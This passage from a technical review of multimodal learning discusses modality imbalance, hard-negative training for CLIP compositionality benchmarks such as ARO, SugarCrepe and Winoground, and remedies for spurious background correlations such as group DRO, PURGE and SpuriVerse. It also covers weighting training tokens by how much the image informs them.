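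The same researchers also tested modulation when the fast modality was misleading and when it was informative. In the first condition, the fast modality predicted the answer perfectly in training but not in the test, while the slower modality was informative in both. Modulation with noise strongly suppressed the fast modality, but test accuracy stayed at 10.1%. Training accuracy still reached 100%, so the network had presumably learned the spurious feature anyway, only more slowly. Learning speed did not distinguish the second condition from the first, so modulation suppressed the informative fast modality too, and test accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.4%.

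An earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues had a better outcome. Their network received a grey image and a coloured image of each digit, and the colour strongly predicted the digit in training but not in the test. Ordinary joint training reached 45% accuracy, while a network given only the grey images reached 99%. Their remedy gives each branch its own loss and, when one modality falls behind, inserts training steps that cut its branch off from the other. The slower branch then has to learn from its own input, whereas slowing the fast modality leaves a joint loss that the network can still reduce by using the spurious feature. The remedy raised accuracy to 91%, compared with 74% when the steps were inserted at random. On images of 3D objects and on hand gestures, it gained at most 1.3 points, and inserting the steps at random did equally well on the objects.

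### Larger vision-language and audio-visual models

*Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains* (Naseer, Azhar and Mahapatra, 2026) tested gradient balancing in BLIP, a model that writes captions for images. Early in training, BLIP's language decoder received roughly four to nine times as much gradient per parameter as its vision encoder. The researchers rescaled the gradients at every step to make the two equal, and compared this with lowering the learning rate. They scored the captions with BLEU-4, which measures how many short phrases a caption shares with human-written ones.

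| Training | Underwater | Aerial | Medical scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | 0.242 | 0.446 | 0.0215 |
| One tenth of the learning rate | 0.284 | 0.479 | 0.0238 |
| One tenth of the learning rate, equal gradients | 0.304 | 0.468 | 0.0241 |

Equalizing the gradients improved captions for underwater photographs, worsened them for aerial ones and made little difference for medical scans. The lower learning rate accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary training and reduced the gradient imbalance by itself. On aerial images, it made the two gradients almost equal, which left little to correct. BLEU-4 does not measure whether the better captions depended more on the image, since a model can also raise its score by learning the usual phrasing.

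Naseer and colleagues also found a more mundane reason why fine-tuning can leave out vision. LoRA, a popular method that trains small added matrices instead of the whole model, selects layers by name. The names in a commonly reused setting matched only layers in BLIP's text decoder, so the vision encoder did not change. Including the vision encoder's layers improved scores on all three datasets, although it also increased the number of trainable parameters.

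*Pareto LoRA* (2026) applies gradient balancing to models that generate both text and images. When one such model, Emu2, was fine-tuned, text gradients were much larger than image gradients in three of four tasks, and joint training harmed image generation more than text generation. Learning to generate images is a different problem from learning to answer questions about them.

Video can also be the dominant modality. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that models given video and sound rely mainly on the video, even for questions about the sound. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni described a helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct" when it had only inferred the sound from the picture. The paper traces this bias to the vision-language models these systems are built on. *When Language Overrules* (2025) similarly links the dominance of text in other models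 partly to their much larger text pretraining. Pretraining can therefore give one modality an advantage before joint training begins.

The training labels can also favour one modality. According to *Listening without Looking* (2025), a captioning model trained on descriptions of sounds underused the video. Training it on captions that described both sounds and images greatly improved its results on a test whose captions also described both. Part of the improvement may come from matching the style of the test captions. Still, rebalancing the gradients gives the model no reason to describe what is visible if the training captions never mention it.

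## Hard negatives for contrastive image-text models

Detailed captions do not help if the training task can be solved without the details. This problem affects CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image but does not produce text. It also matters for vision-language models, because many take their vision encoder from CLIP or a similar model. Researchers have tried to fix it with hard negatives, which are wrong captions or images that closely resemble the right ones.

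### How contrastive training works

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. An image encoder turns each image into a single vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. The score s(i, j) of image i with caption j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. In a batch of N matching pairs, the model has to find the right caption for each image among all N captions:

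image loss = − (1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

The temperature τ is learned and controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. A second loss has the same form but compares each caption with all N images. The total loss is the average of the two.

CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, but few captions in a random batch describe the same objects as a given image. Suppose a photograph of a horse eating grass has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with every other caption in the batch. At the lowest temperature CLIP allowed, 0.01, the loss for this image is about 0.00007. A model can achieve this loss by recognising the horse and the grass and treating the caption as a "bag of words", ignoring word order.

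Adding the caption "the grass is eating the horse" to a batch that contains an image captioned "the horse is eating the grass" penalizes a model that ignores word order. The model gives both captions the same score, so the correct one gets a probability of at most one half, and the loss for the image is at least log 2, or about 0.69.

### Testing whether word order matters

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark that tests whether models are sensitive to how a caption's words are arranged. In its relation test, a model is given an image and must choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The image-text models CLIP and BLIP both chose correctly 59% of the time, where chance is 50%, and BLIP gave the reversed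 horse caption a probability of 81%. Another test swaps attributes, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP scored 62% on this test and BLIP scored 88%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled all the words in the captions of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and had models find the right caption for each of 5,000 images. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 34% of the images, down from 50% before shuffling. BLIP's figure fell from 81% to 69%. The researchers describe such losses as marginal, which understates CLIP's drop. But CLIP was still choosing from thousands of captions, so the words are often enough to identify a correct caption without their order.

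### Adding reordered captions and similar images

NegCLIP fine-tunes CLIP on COCO, using altered captions and similar images as hard negatives. A program alters each caption by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases, for example turning "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" into "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". For each image, the batch also includes one of its three nearest neighbours, with that neighbour's true and altered captions. The altered captions count as wrong answers when the model matches images to captions. They have no matching image, so the loss for matching captions to images excludes them.

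As a control, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO without the hard negatives:

| Test | Chance | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50% | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 20% | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 20% | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| ImageNet classification | – | 75% | 74% | 72% |

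Hard negatives account for 18 of the 22 points gained on relations and for all of the gain on word order, where ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse.

The results for individual relations are less encouraging. Accuracy rose from 57% to 100% on "eating" and from 47% to 99% on "wearing", where the reversed caption is usually absurd. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", where both orders are equally plausible, NegCLIP scored 50%. These two relations make up about two thirds of the test cases, but they hardly affect the 81% average because it gives every relation equal weight. On "behind", accuracy fell from 56% to 29%.

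This pattern suggests that NegCLIP partly learned which captions sound plausible. An altered caption is wrong for every image in the batch, so the text encoder can lower the loss by mapping implausible captions to vectors that have low similarity to every image.

### Tests that text-only models can pass

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang et al., 2023) tested ARO and two similar benchmarks without the images, using a grammar checker and Vera, a language model that estimates how plausible a statement is. On nine of the ten tests, at least one of these beat all 17 CLIP models in the comparison. On ARO's attribute test, Vera scored 83% without the images, while NegCLIP scored 71% and the best of the 17 CLIP models scored 63% with them.

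To build a better test, called SugarCrepe, the researchers had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions for COCO photographs. People then removed any that were true of the image. For each remaining case in which Vera and the grammar checker favoured the correct caption by certain margins, the researchers kept another with roughly the opposite margins, so both text-only models score about 50% on the final 7,512 cases.

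The table compares SugarCrepe with tests made by applying the earlier benchmarks' rules to COCO captions. The wrong captions are made by replacing a word, swapping two words or adding something not in the image.

| Training | Old rules, replace | Old rules, swap | SugarCrepe, replace | SugarCrepe, swap | SugarCrepe, add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.7% | 71.6% | 80.8% | 63.3% | 75.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.1% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
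| NegCLIP | 85.7% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| People | 95.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

NegCLIP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 25.5 points to 4.5 on swapped captions, and from 8.7 to 0.6 on replaced words. Hsieh and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of NegCLIP on one kind of negative at a time, and none beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than 5.4 points on SugarCrepe. These gains may not all come from using the images, because the balancing removes only the clues that Vera and the grammar checker detect, and the researchers acknowledge that others may remain.

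Later papers still report gains on the older kind of test. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) improves NegCLIP by 3.1% on the relation part of VL-CheckList, where Vera scores 86% without images. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) adds hard negatives for negation and gains about 50 points on the CC-Neg benchmark. Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of SugarCrepe because words like "not" can reveal which caption is wrong, so such a gain needs a text-only control. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some models fine-tuned on artificial negation data collapse and match queries to unrelated images.

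### Oversensitivity to harmless changes

Hard negatives train a model to notice changes in wording that alter a caption's meaning, but not to ignore changes that preserve it. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested both abilities by adding a third caption that reworded the original without changing its meaning. For "cutting board next to pan", the wrong caption was "cutting board far from pan" and the reworded one was "cutting board near pan". A model had to score both correct captions above the wrong one.

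When a third caption was added to the usual two-caption test, CLIP's accuracy fell by 12.9%, and that of models trained on hard negatives fell by up to 38.7%. Some drop is expected because a third caption lowers chance accuracy from one half to one third, but this applies equally to CLIP. In one example, a model trained on hard negatives gave a picture of brown grass a score of 0.152 with "brown grass", 0.143 with "blue grass" and 0.134 with "chestnut grass". It had learned to lower the score when a word was changed, whether or not the new word was wrong.

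Training on 591,753 harmless rewordings as well as hard negatives reduced the problem and kept most of the gains on existing benchmarks. But training on one type of harmless rewording, either swaps or word replacements, helped with that type and not the other.

### Tests with two images

A second image prevents a model from succeeding by plausibility alone, as in a counterfactual pair. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, wrote 400 examples that each have two images and two captions containing the same words, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and the same sentence with the tree and the cart exchanged. The text score is the pair accuracy for choosing the right caption, so a text-only model scores zero. The image score is the share of examples in which the model picks the right image for both captions, and the group score requires all four choices to be correct:

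both s(1, 1) and s(2, 2) > both s(1, 2) and s(2, 1)

Winoground's group score counts an example as correct only if a model scores both matching image-caption pairs above both mismatched pairs. Random scores would achieve this one time in six, because any two of the four scores are equally likely to be the two highest. CLIP had a group score of 8%, below the 17% expected by chance, and people scored 86%. A model can do worse than chance if it consistently favours one image or one caption. Some Winoground examples are also difficult for reasons other than word order, because they require common sense or contain details that are hard to see.

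*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) used the group score on two larger tests. BiVLC is based on COCO and covers the same kinds of change as SugarCrepe, but each altered caption has a matching image. BiSCoR-Ctrl consists of computer-rendered scenes in which, for example, two objects swap colours.

| Training | SugarCrepe | BiVLC | BiVLC, swaps only | BiSCoR-Ctrl |
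|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 73.0% | 36.8% | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO | 81.0% | 47.5% | 20.9% | 1.4% |
| NegCLIP | 83.6% | 44.9% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| TripletCLIP | 82.6% | 35.2% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on generated pairs | 85.5% | 57.5% | 27.9% | 1.9% |

NegCLIP, which is trained with hard negatives, scored 2.6 points higher than an ordinarily fine-tuned model on SugarCrepe but 2.6 points lower on BiVLC. The two models come from different research groups, so small differences may reflect other training settings, but there is no sign of a benefit that depends on the image.

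### Generated images and denser captions

Fine-tuning on TROHN-Img, a dataset that extends COCO with artificial wrong captions and generated images, raised the BiVLC score by 10 points over fine-tuning on COCO alone, and by 7 points on swaps. A model cannot achieve this gain from text alone, but it might still learn to match altered captions with images that look generated, without checking what the images show. On BiSCoR-Ctrl, where a program renders both images in the same style, the gain was only half a point. That could mean the model had learned such a shortcut, or that its training on photographs did not transfer to rendered scenes.

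Training on generated images does not always improve results either. TripletCLIP also trains on generated captions and images, though from a different source dataset, and it scored lower than the original CLIP on BiVLC.

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) joins two existing images and swaps a word between their captions, which avoids the need to generate images. Both words still refer to something in the combined image, so recognising the objects is not enough to reject the wrong caption. The text encoder could still detect the wrong caption from its odd wording.

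Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-CLIP*, address that shortcut in the loss. They compare the same two captions on the matching image and on an unrelated one:

margin(image) = s(image, correct caption) − s(image, wrong caption)

The loss trains the margin to be larger on the matching image than on a non-matching one. If a caption's plausibility adds 0.1 to its score on every image, both margins rise by 0.1 and their difference stays the same, so a preference based only on text no longer helps. Wei and colleagues report that this reduces reliance on language priors, and that the full method corrects some attribute errors but introduces new spatial ones. A model could still take a shortcut by recognising a horse and grass and favouring the plausible caption more strongly when both are present. Using a counterfactual image with the same objects in a different relation would prevent this.

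*Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on long descriptions with a loss that emphasises hard negatives. On DOCCI, a retrieval benchmark with detailed captions, the model ranked the right match first 84.3% of the time after one pass through the training data, a higher rate than three competing methods reached by the end of training. Every caption in ordinary retrieval correctly describes some image, so a model cannot pick the right one by plausibility alone. The gain must therefore involve the images, but it need not involve word order, since longer captions also name more objects and attributes.

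### Comparing parts instead of whole images

Miranda and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is CLIP's use of one vector for the whole image and one for the whole caption. To test this, they left CLIP unchanged but divided each image into crops and each caption into phrases such as "black cat". They scored each phrase against its best-matching crop and averaged the scores. On BiSCoR-Ctrl, this raised CLIP's group score from 1.4% to 24.9%, and that of the largest SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, from 4.8% to 56.4%. CLIP reached 76.5% on colours but only 4.7% on sizes, perhaps because cropping removes the objects needed to judge relative size. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) also places the problem in the comparison between image and text.

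The same researchers then trained a small network to compare the vectors of individual image patches and words, again without changing CLIP. After training on COCO, it scored 45.7% on BiVLC and 15.1% on BiSCoR-Ctrl. A network of the same design given only the two overall vectors scored 1.2% on BiSCoR-Ctrl, so the gain did not come from the extra parameters. But 15.1% is still slightly below chance. With Perception Encoder, another newer model, the BiSCoR-Ctrl score rose from 8.5% to 30.0%, which is clearly above chance. Training on the generated pairs instead of COCO lowered that score to 24.0% but raised the BiVLC score from 53.3% to 67.1%.

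Vision-language models process visual tokens and words together, and they do much better than CLIP on Winoground. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports a group score of 54.8% for Molmo-7B after training to prefer correct captions over hard negatives. The paper's own method, which adds structured reasoning at test time without retraining, reached 66.0%. Neither score shows how much the hard negatives contributed, which would require comparing Molmo-7B trained with and without them.

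## Separating objects from their usual backgrounds

Hard negatives deal with misleading clues in captions, but images contain misleading clues too. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that one CLIP model recognised 98% of polar bears photographed on snow but only 71% of those on grass. The image-removal test would not detect a model's reliance on snow to recognise polar bears, just as it would not detect reliance on grass to recognise cows.

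### How much accuracy depends on the background

The polar bears come from CounterAnimal, a dataset that Wang and colleagues built from wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and tested one CLIP model on each combination of animal and background. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which this model did best and worst, provided that its accuracy differed by more than 5 points. Other models then had to name the same animals, choosing from 1,000 classes:

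| Model | Training data | Easy background | Hard background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
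| ConvNext-L classifier | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger models and carefully filtered training data reduced the drop in accuracy, while more data of the same kind had little effect. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, which had only 20 names to choose from, fell from 40% to 30% accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. But they selected the photographs using a CLIP model's errors, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage.

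The drop may have causes other than the background, since an animal in an unusual place might also be smaller, partly hidden or in an odd pose. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by cutting out each animal and placing it on plain grey. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the drop shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so the background accounted for less than half of it. They used the correct label to choose among cut-outs, but choosing without it left almost the same drop (8.8 points). In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), a smaller CLIP model's drop shrank even less, from 15.5 points to 13.2, when the model received only the animal.

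A cleaner test puts the same object on different backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset does this by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of water or land. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88% of waterbirds on water but 70% on land, and 99% of landbirds on land but 91% on water. Since the birds were the same, these drops come from the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) extends the idea to 33 kinds of object, each on many backgrounds.

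### Giving rare combinations more weight

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds to test a remedy called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). The dataset has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose just 1.2 points of average training accuracy. Group DRO therefore replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

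worst-group loss = max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Training works as follows:

1. Label every training image with its group.
2. Compute the loss on images from a group, and multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant.
3. Rescale the weights of all the groups so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the model, multiplying the gradient from each image by its group's weight.

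With η = 0.1, a loss of 2.0 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22, and a loss of 0.2 multiplies it by 1.02. The weight gradually shifts to the group with the highest loss. The model does not receive the group labels as input, so it doesn't need them at test time.

Large networks can defeat this method by memorising the training images. Once the loss is near zero in every group, there is no worst group left to prioritise. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a dataset of faces in which hair colour correlates with gender. Group DRO and ordinary training both classified almost every training image correctly, and both scored 41.1% on the worst test group. The method worked when they also penalised large weights in the network or stopped training early. With the best settings for each method, an image classifier trained on Waterbirds gave these results:

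| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| All groups sampled equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Equal sampling is much simpler and produced 24 of the 28 points gained, but it is less reliable. On a text dataset where words like "never" were the spurious feature, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%. Equal sampling uses fixed weights, which cannot adjust when some groups are easier to learn than others.

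Worst-group accuracy is good evidence of whether a model relies on the background, because a model that used only the background would score zero on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. But group DRO needs group labels and at least some examples of the rare combinations. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) sets a harder task with CounterAnimal photographs, in which each animal appears on only one kind of background during training, so no choice of group weights can help. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) avoids the need for group labels by focusing on the training images that CLIP misclassifies, although some of those may just be difficult photographs.

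### Describing the spurious feature in words

Because CLIP compares images with text, a researcher can also describe the unwanted feature in words. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, start by running an object detector over the images of each class. For every object s that it finds, they compare CLIP's accuracy with and without that object in the picture:

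δ(s) = accuracy when s is present − accuracy when s is absent

CLIP recognised babies' dummies less accurately when there was no baby in the picture. A person then decides whether each object or attribute with a large δ is spurious. Water is a spurious clue for boats, but yellow is a legitimate clue for taxis even though not all taxis are yellow. CounterAnimal showed that a gap in accuracy can also arise because the images without the feature are harder for other reasons.

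The next step fine-tunes only the layers that map CLIP's image and text features into their shared space. It adds terms to CLIP's usual contrastive loss that make members of the same group more similar and members of different groups less similar. Some terms group examples by class and others by the spurious attribute. The attribute terms can use either images or text descriptions, but only the image version requires a label for each image. These terms are meant to separate "water" from "waterbird" while leaving the model able to recognise water.

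With the new losses, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for one version of CLIP and 32 points higher for another. The paper's abstract also reports that average accuracy stayed the same. But a later comparison for the first version lists average accuracies of 84.7% with the new losses and 93.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, so the method may have lowered average accuracy considerably.

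### Unlearning the association

That comparison comes from *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies unlearning (training a model to lose something it has learned) to models that generate text. Its method, PURGE, divides images according to whether they contain an object and whether they contain a cue that usually accompanies it. In the most successful version, a language model suggests the cues and a detector looks for them. If the object is a surfboard and the cue is the sea, the training data would be:

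- **Retain set:** images with a surfboard but no sea.
- **Forget set:** images with the sea but no surfboard.

The model answers the question "Is there a surfboard in the image?" Training makes "yes" more probable on the retain set and less probable on the forget set:

loss = − log P(yes | retain image) + (2λ/β) log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the probability of "yes" on a forget image divided by the original model's probability of "yes" on that image. The constants λ and β control how strongly the model forgets. The researchers used about 8,000 images of each kind from COCO and left the vision encoder unchanged.

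This design could replace one shortcut with its reverse. The sea is absent from every image in the retain set and present in every image in the forget set, so a model could reduce the loss by answering "yes" whenever there is no sea. It would then fail on the two combinations left out of training, which are surfboards at sea and images with neither a surfboard nor the sea. The researchers tested the models on new images of all four combinations. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 46% to 63% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 32% to 60% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, so the models had not simply learned the reversed rule.

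In another test, the images contained an object's typical surroundings but not the object. The base model wrongly reported the object in 56 to 65% of cases, and this version of PURGE cut the rate to between 20 and 23%. LLaVA's share of "yes" answers on POPE rose from 37% to 48%, close to the correct 50%, so the drop probably doesn't come from answering "no" more often. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper reports the trained LLaVA's score on MM-SpuBench, a benchmark of spurious correlations, as 71.9% in one table and 78.3% in another.

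The experiments with vision-language models also lack an important control, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the same images with the correct answers. The paper does include a similar control for CLIP on Waterbirds:

| Training of CLIP | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 54.4% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| Losses of Yang, Nushi and colleagues | 84.7% | 77.5% |
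| Ordinary, on PURGE's version of the data | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| PURGE | 90.9% | 79.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on PURGE's version of the data raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 77.1%. Unlearning added only 2.5 points, but average accuracy was almost 10 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Whether the lesson carries over to new correlations

All these methods target particular correlations. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, asked whether training on many correlations would help with others. They built a benchmark, SpuriVerse, from errors that GPT-4o had made on existing tests:

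1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations and suggested the features responsible. People reviewed them and accepted 194.
3. For each accepted question, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
4. The researchers kept a question if the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

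In one example, the question is about the weather, and the image shows a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine. The process left 124 correlations, each with one original image and ten generated images that contain the misleading feature. Some may have been included by chance, because a 30-point drop is a difference of only three images out of ten. A model that was right half the time on both sets of images would show a drop at least that large about 13% of the time.

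Fifteen models scored 15 to 38% on the original images, below the 41% expected from guessing, but 64 to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. GPT-4o was bound to score low because the questions were ones it had already got wrong. The other models' scores suggest they make many of the same mistakes. Adding a warning about spurious features to the prompt helped, but the best result was only 52%.

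The researchers then fine-tuned two models on about 80% of the correlations, including those used for validation, and tested them on the rest. The results are averages over five different splits:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, new correlations | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, new correlations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
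| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The gain carried over to correlations that were not in the training data. A similar number of ordinary questions helped little or not at all, so the gain did not come from practice with multiple-choice questions. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distractions and attending to the whole scene.

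The worse results on ordinary questions suggest another explanation. In every training example, the answer that looks most likely is wrong, so a model could learn to avoid the obvious answer. This would raise scores on new correlations but lower them on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Methods tested on VQA-CP could raise their scores in a similar way. Avoiding the obvious answer would work particularly well here because many questions have few options. If every question has either two or four options, a chance level of 41% means that about 63% of questions have two, and on those, rejecting the wrong option leaves only the correct one.

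The pictures without the misleading feature could help separate these explanations. With no umbrella in the scene, "sunny" is the obvious answer, and a model that had learned to avoid obvious answers would get it wrong. Yang, Lee and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned models did on those pictures, or how much of the gain remained after blind training.

### Searching for unknown correlations

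Someone has to identify a correlation before removing it, unless training on varied examples works. Group DRO requires group labels, and PURGE requires a list of cues. Editing a model's weights directly has the same limitation. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), GPT-5-mini rates how strongly each of 4,096 components of CLIP relates to backgrounds or locations, and the method switches off the highly rated ones. This automates the search for the components, but the researchers still had to decide that backgrounds were the problem.

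Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for associations that nobody has specified. Their method starts with a collection of images of one concept, such as "person". A captioning model describes each image, and a language model extracts the objects and attributes mentioned, such as "smiling" or "black shirt". The model under examination then ranks the images by how well they match the query "person". For each attribute e, the method computes:

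Δ(e) = share of top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

A positive value means the model favours images with that attribute. The method needs no labels or classification task, whereas Yang, Nushi and colleagues need correct class labels to measure accuracy.

The captioning model makes mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. If it mentions an attribute in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, the expected measurement is:

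measured Δ = (α − β) × true Δ

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 14. This assumes the error rates are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest. A captioning model that shared the ranking model's associations could break this assumption, for example by mentioning smiles more readily in images the ranking model prefers.

On a dataset of faces, the query "person" made the model AIMv2 favour images described as showing an Asian woman by 19 points and smiling people by 12. Parent and colleagues checked 15 associations from several models on a second dataset of faces, and 14 had the same direction. This is good evidence that the associations come from the models and not just from one set of photographs.

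The other tests are less informative about spurious correlations. On Waterbirds, the method extracted words such as "water" and "forest", which shows that the captions mention backgrounds but not that the method linked them to types of bird. In another test, the 16 attributes with the largest differences were used to predict which images a CLIP model would rank in its top 5%. The average score was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but relevant attributes could predict the ranking just as well as spurious ones.

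Parent and colleagues acknowledge that frequency cannot show whether an association is harmful, so people still have to judge the results. *From What to How* (2025) also relies on human judgment. It automatically flags components inside CLIP that make unexpectedly large contributions to confident predictions. People then inspected the associated concepts and found over 220 failure cases. Some involved spurious visual features, while others had causes such as text in the image or the two meanings of "crane".

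## Directing the training loss to what the image determines

In some training methods, researchers work out which words in the training answers depend on the image, so they don't need a list of misleading correlations.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training*, labelled the words in 100 web captions and found that only 31.3% related directly to the image. In one of their examples, the caption describes a small house with a lawn, then gives its address and sale price. The photograph can help a model predict "lawn" but not the price, yet the usual training loss weights both equally.

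The usual loss also excludes the language model's outputs at the visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5, which many of these experiments use, has 576 such tokens per image. Researchers have therefore tried both concentrating the loss on words that depend on the image and giving the visual tokens their own targets.

### Measuring how much the image helps with each word

Lee and Hwang measure the benefit of using the image as the loss without it minus the loss with it, which they call visual information gain. They calculate this gain for each token and average over the tokens to get the gain of a whole answer. To estimate the loss without the image, they blur the image until its content is unrecognisable.

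In LLaVA-1.5's training data, they give a gain of 3.59 for "white" and 0.03 for "a". These are differences between natural logarithms, so the image made "white" about 36 times as probable (e^3.59) and "a" only 1.03 times as probable. For example, the image could have raised the probability of "white" from 2% to 72% and of "a" from 90% to 93%.

The gain can also be negative. Lee and Hwang paired one answer, about a white cat sitting next to its bowl, with three photographs. The gain was 0.92 for the matching photograph, 0.41 for one of a cat that wasn't white, and −0.52 for one of a dog.

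A word can describe something visible and still have a low gain, because earlier words may already have made it predictable. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a similar measure fell from 0.39 in the first half of LLaVA's captions to 0.07 in the second half. The paper attributes this drop to language priors that build up as the caption gets longer, but later words may also be easier to predict once the earlier ones have described the scene.

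### Training only on the words with the highest gain

Lee and Hwang use the gain to choose both examples and tokens:

1. Take a model whose connector has already learned to link images with text, and calculate the gain of every training example that has an image.
2. Keep the 70% of examples with the highest gain.
3. Use the lowest gain among these examples as the threshold for tokens.
4. Train on the kept examples, but count only tokens at or above the threshold towards the loss. The other tokens stay in the input, so the model still reads complete sentences.

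The table compares this with ordinary training on all the data. The hallucination column gives the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image.

| Model | Tokens counted | MMBench | CV-Bench | Captions with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 66% | 65.5 → 66.3 | 59.2 → 62.5 | 52.9% → 47.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 21% | 67.5 → 68.7 | 60.2 → 62.9 | 52.0% → 48.2% |
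| ShareGPT4V 7B | 65% | 65.9 → 67.8 | 60.2 → 63.9 | 28.1% → 25.7% |
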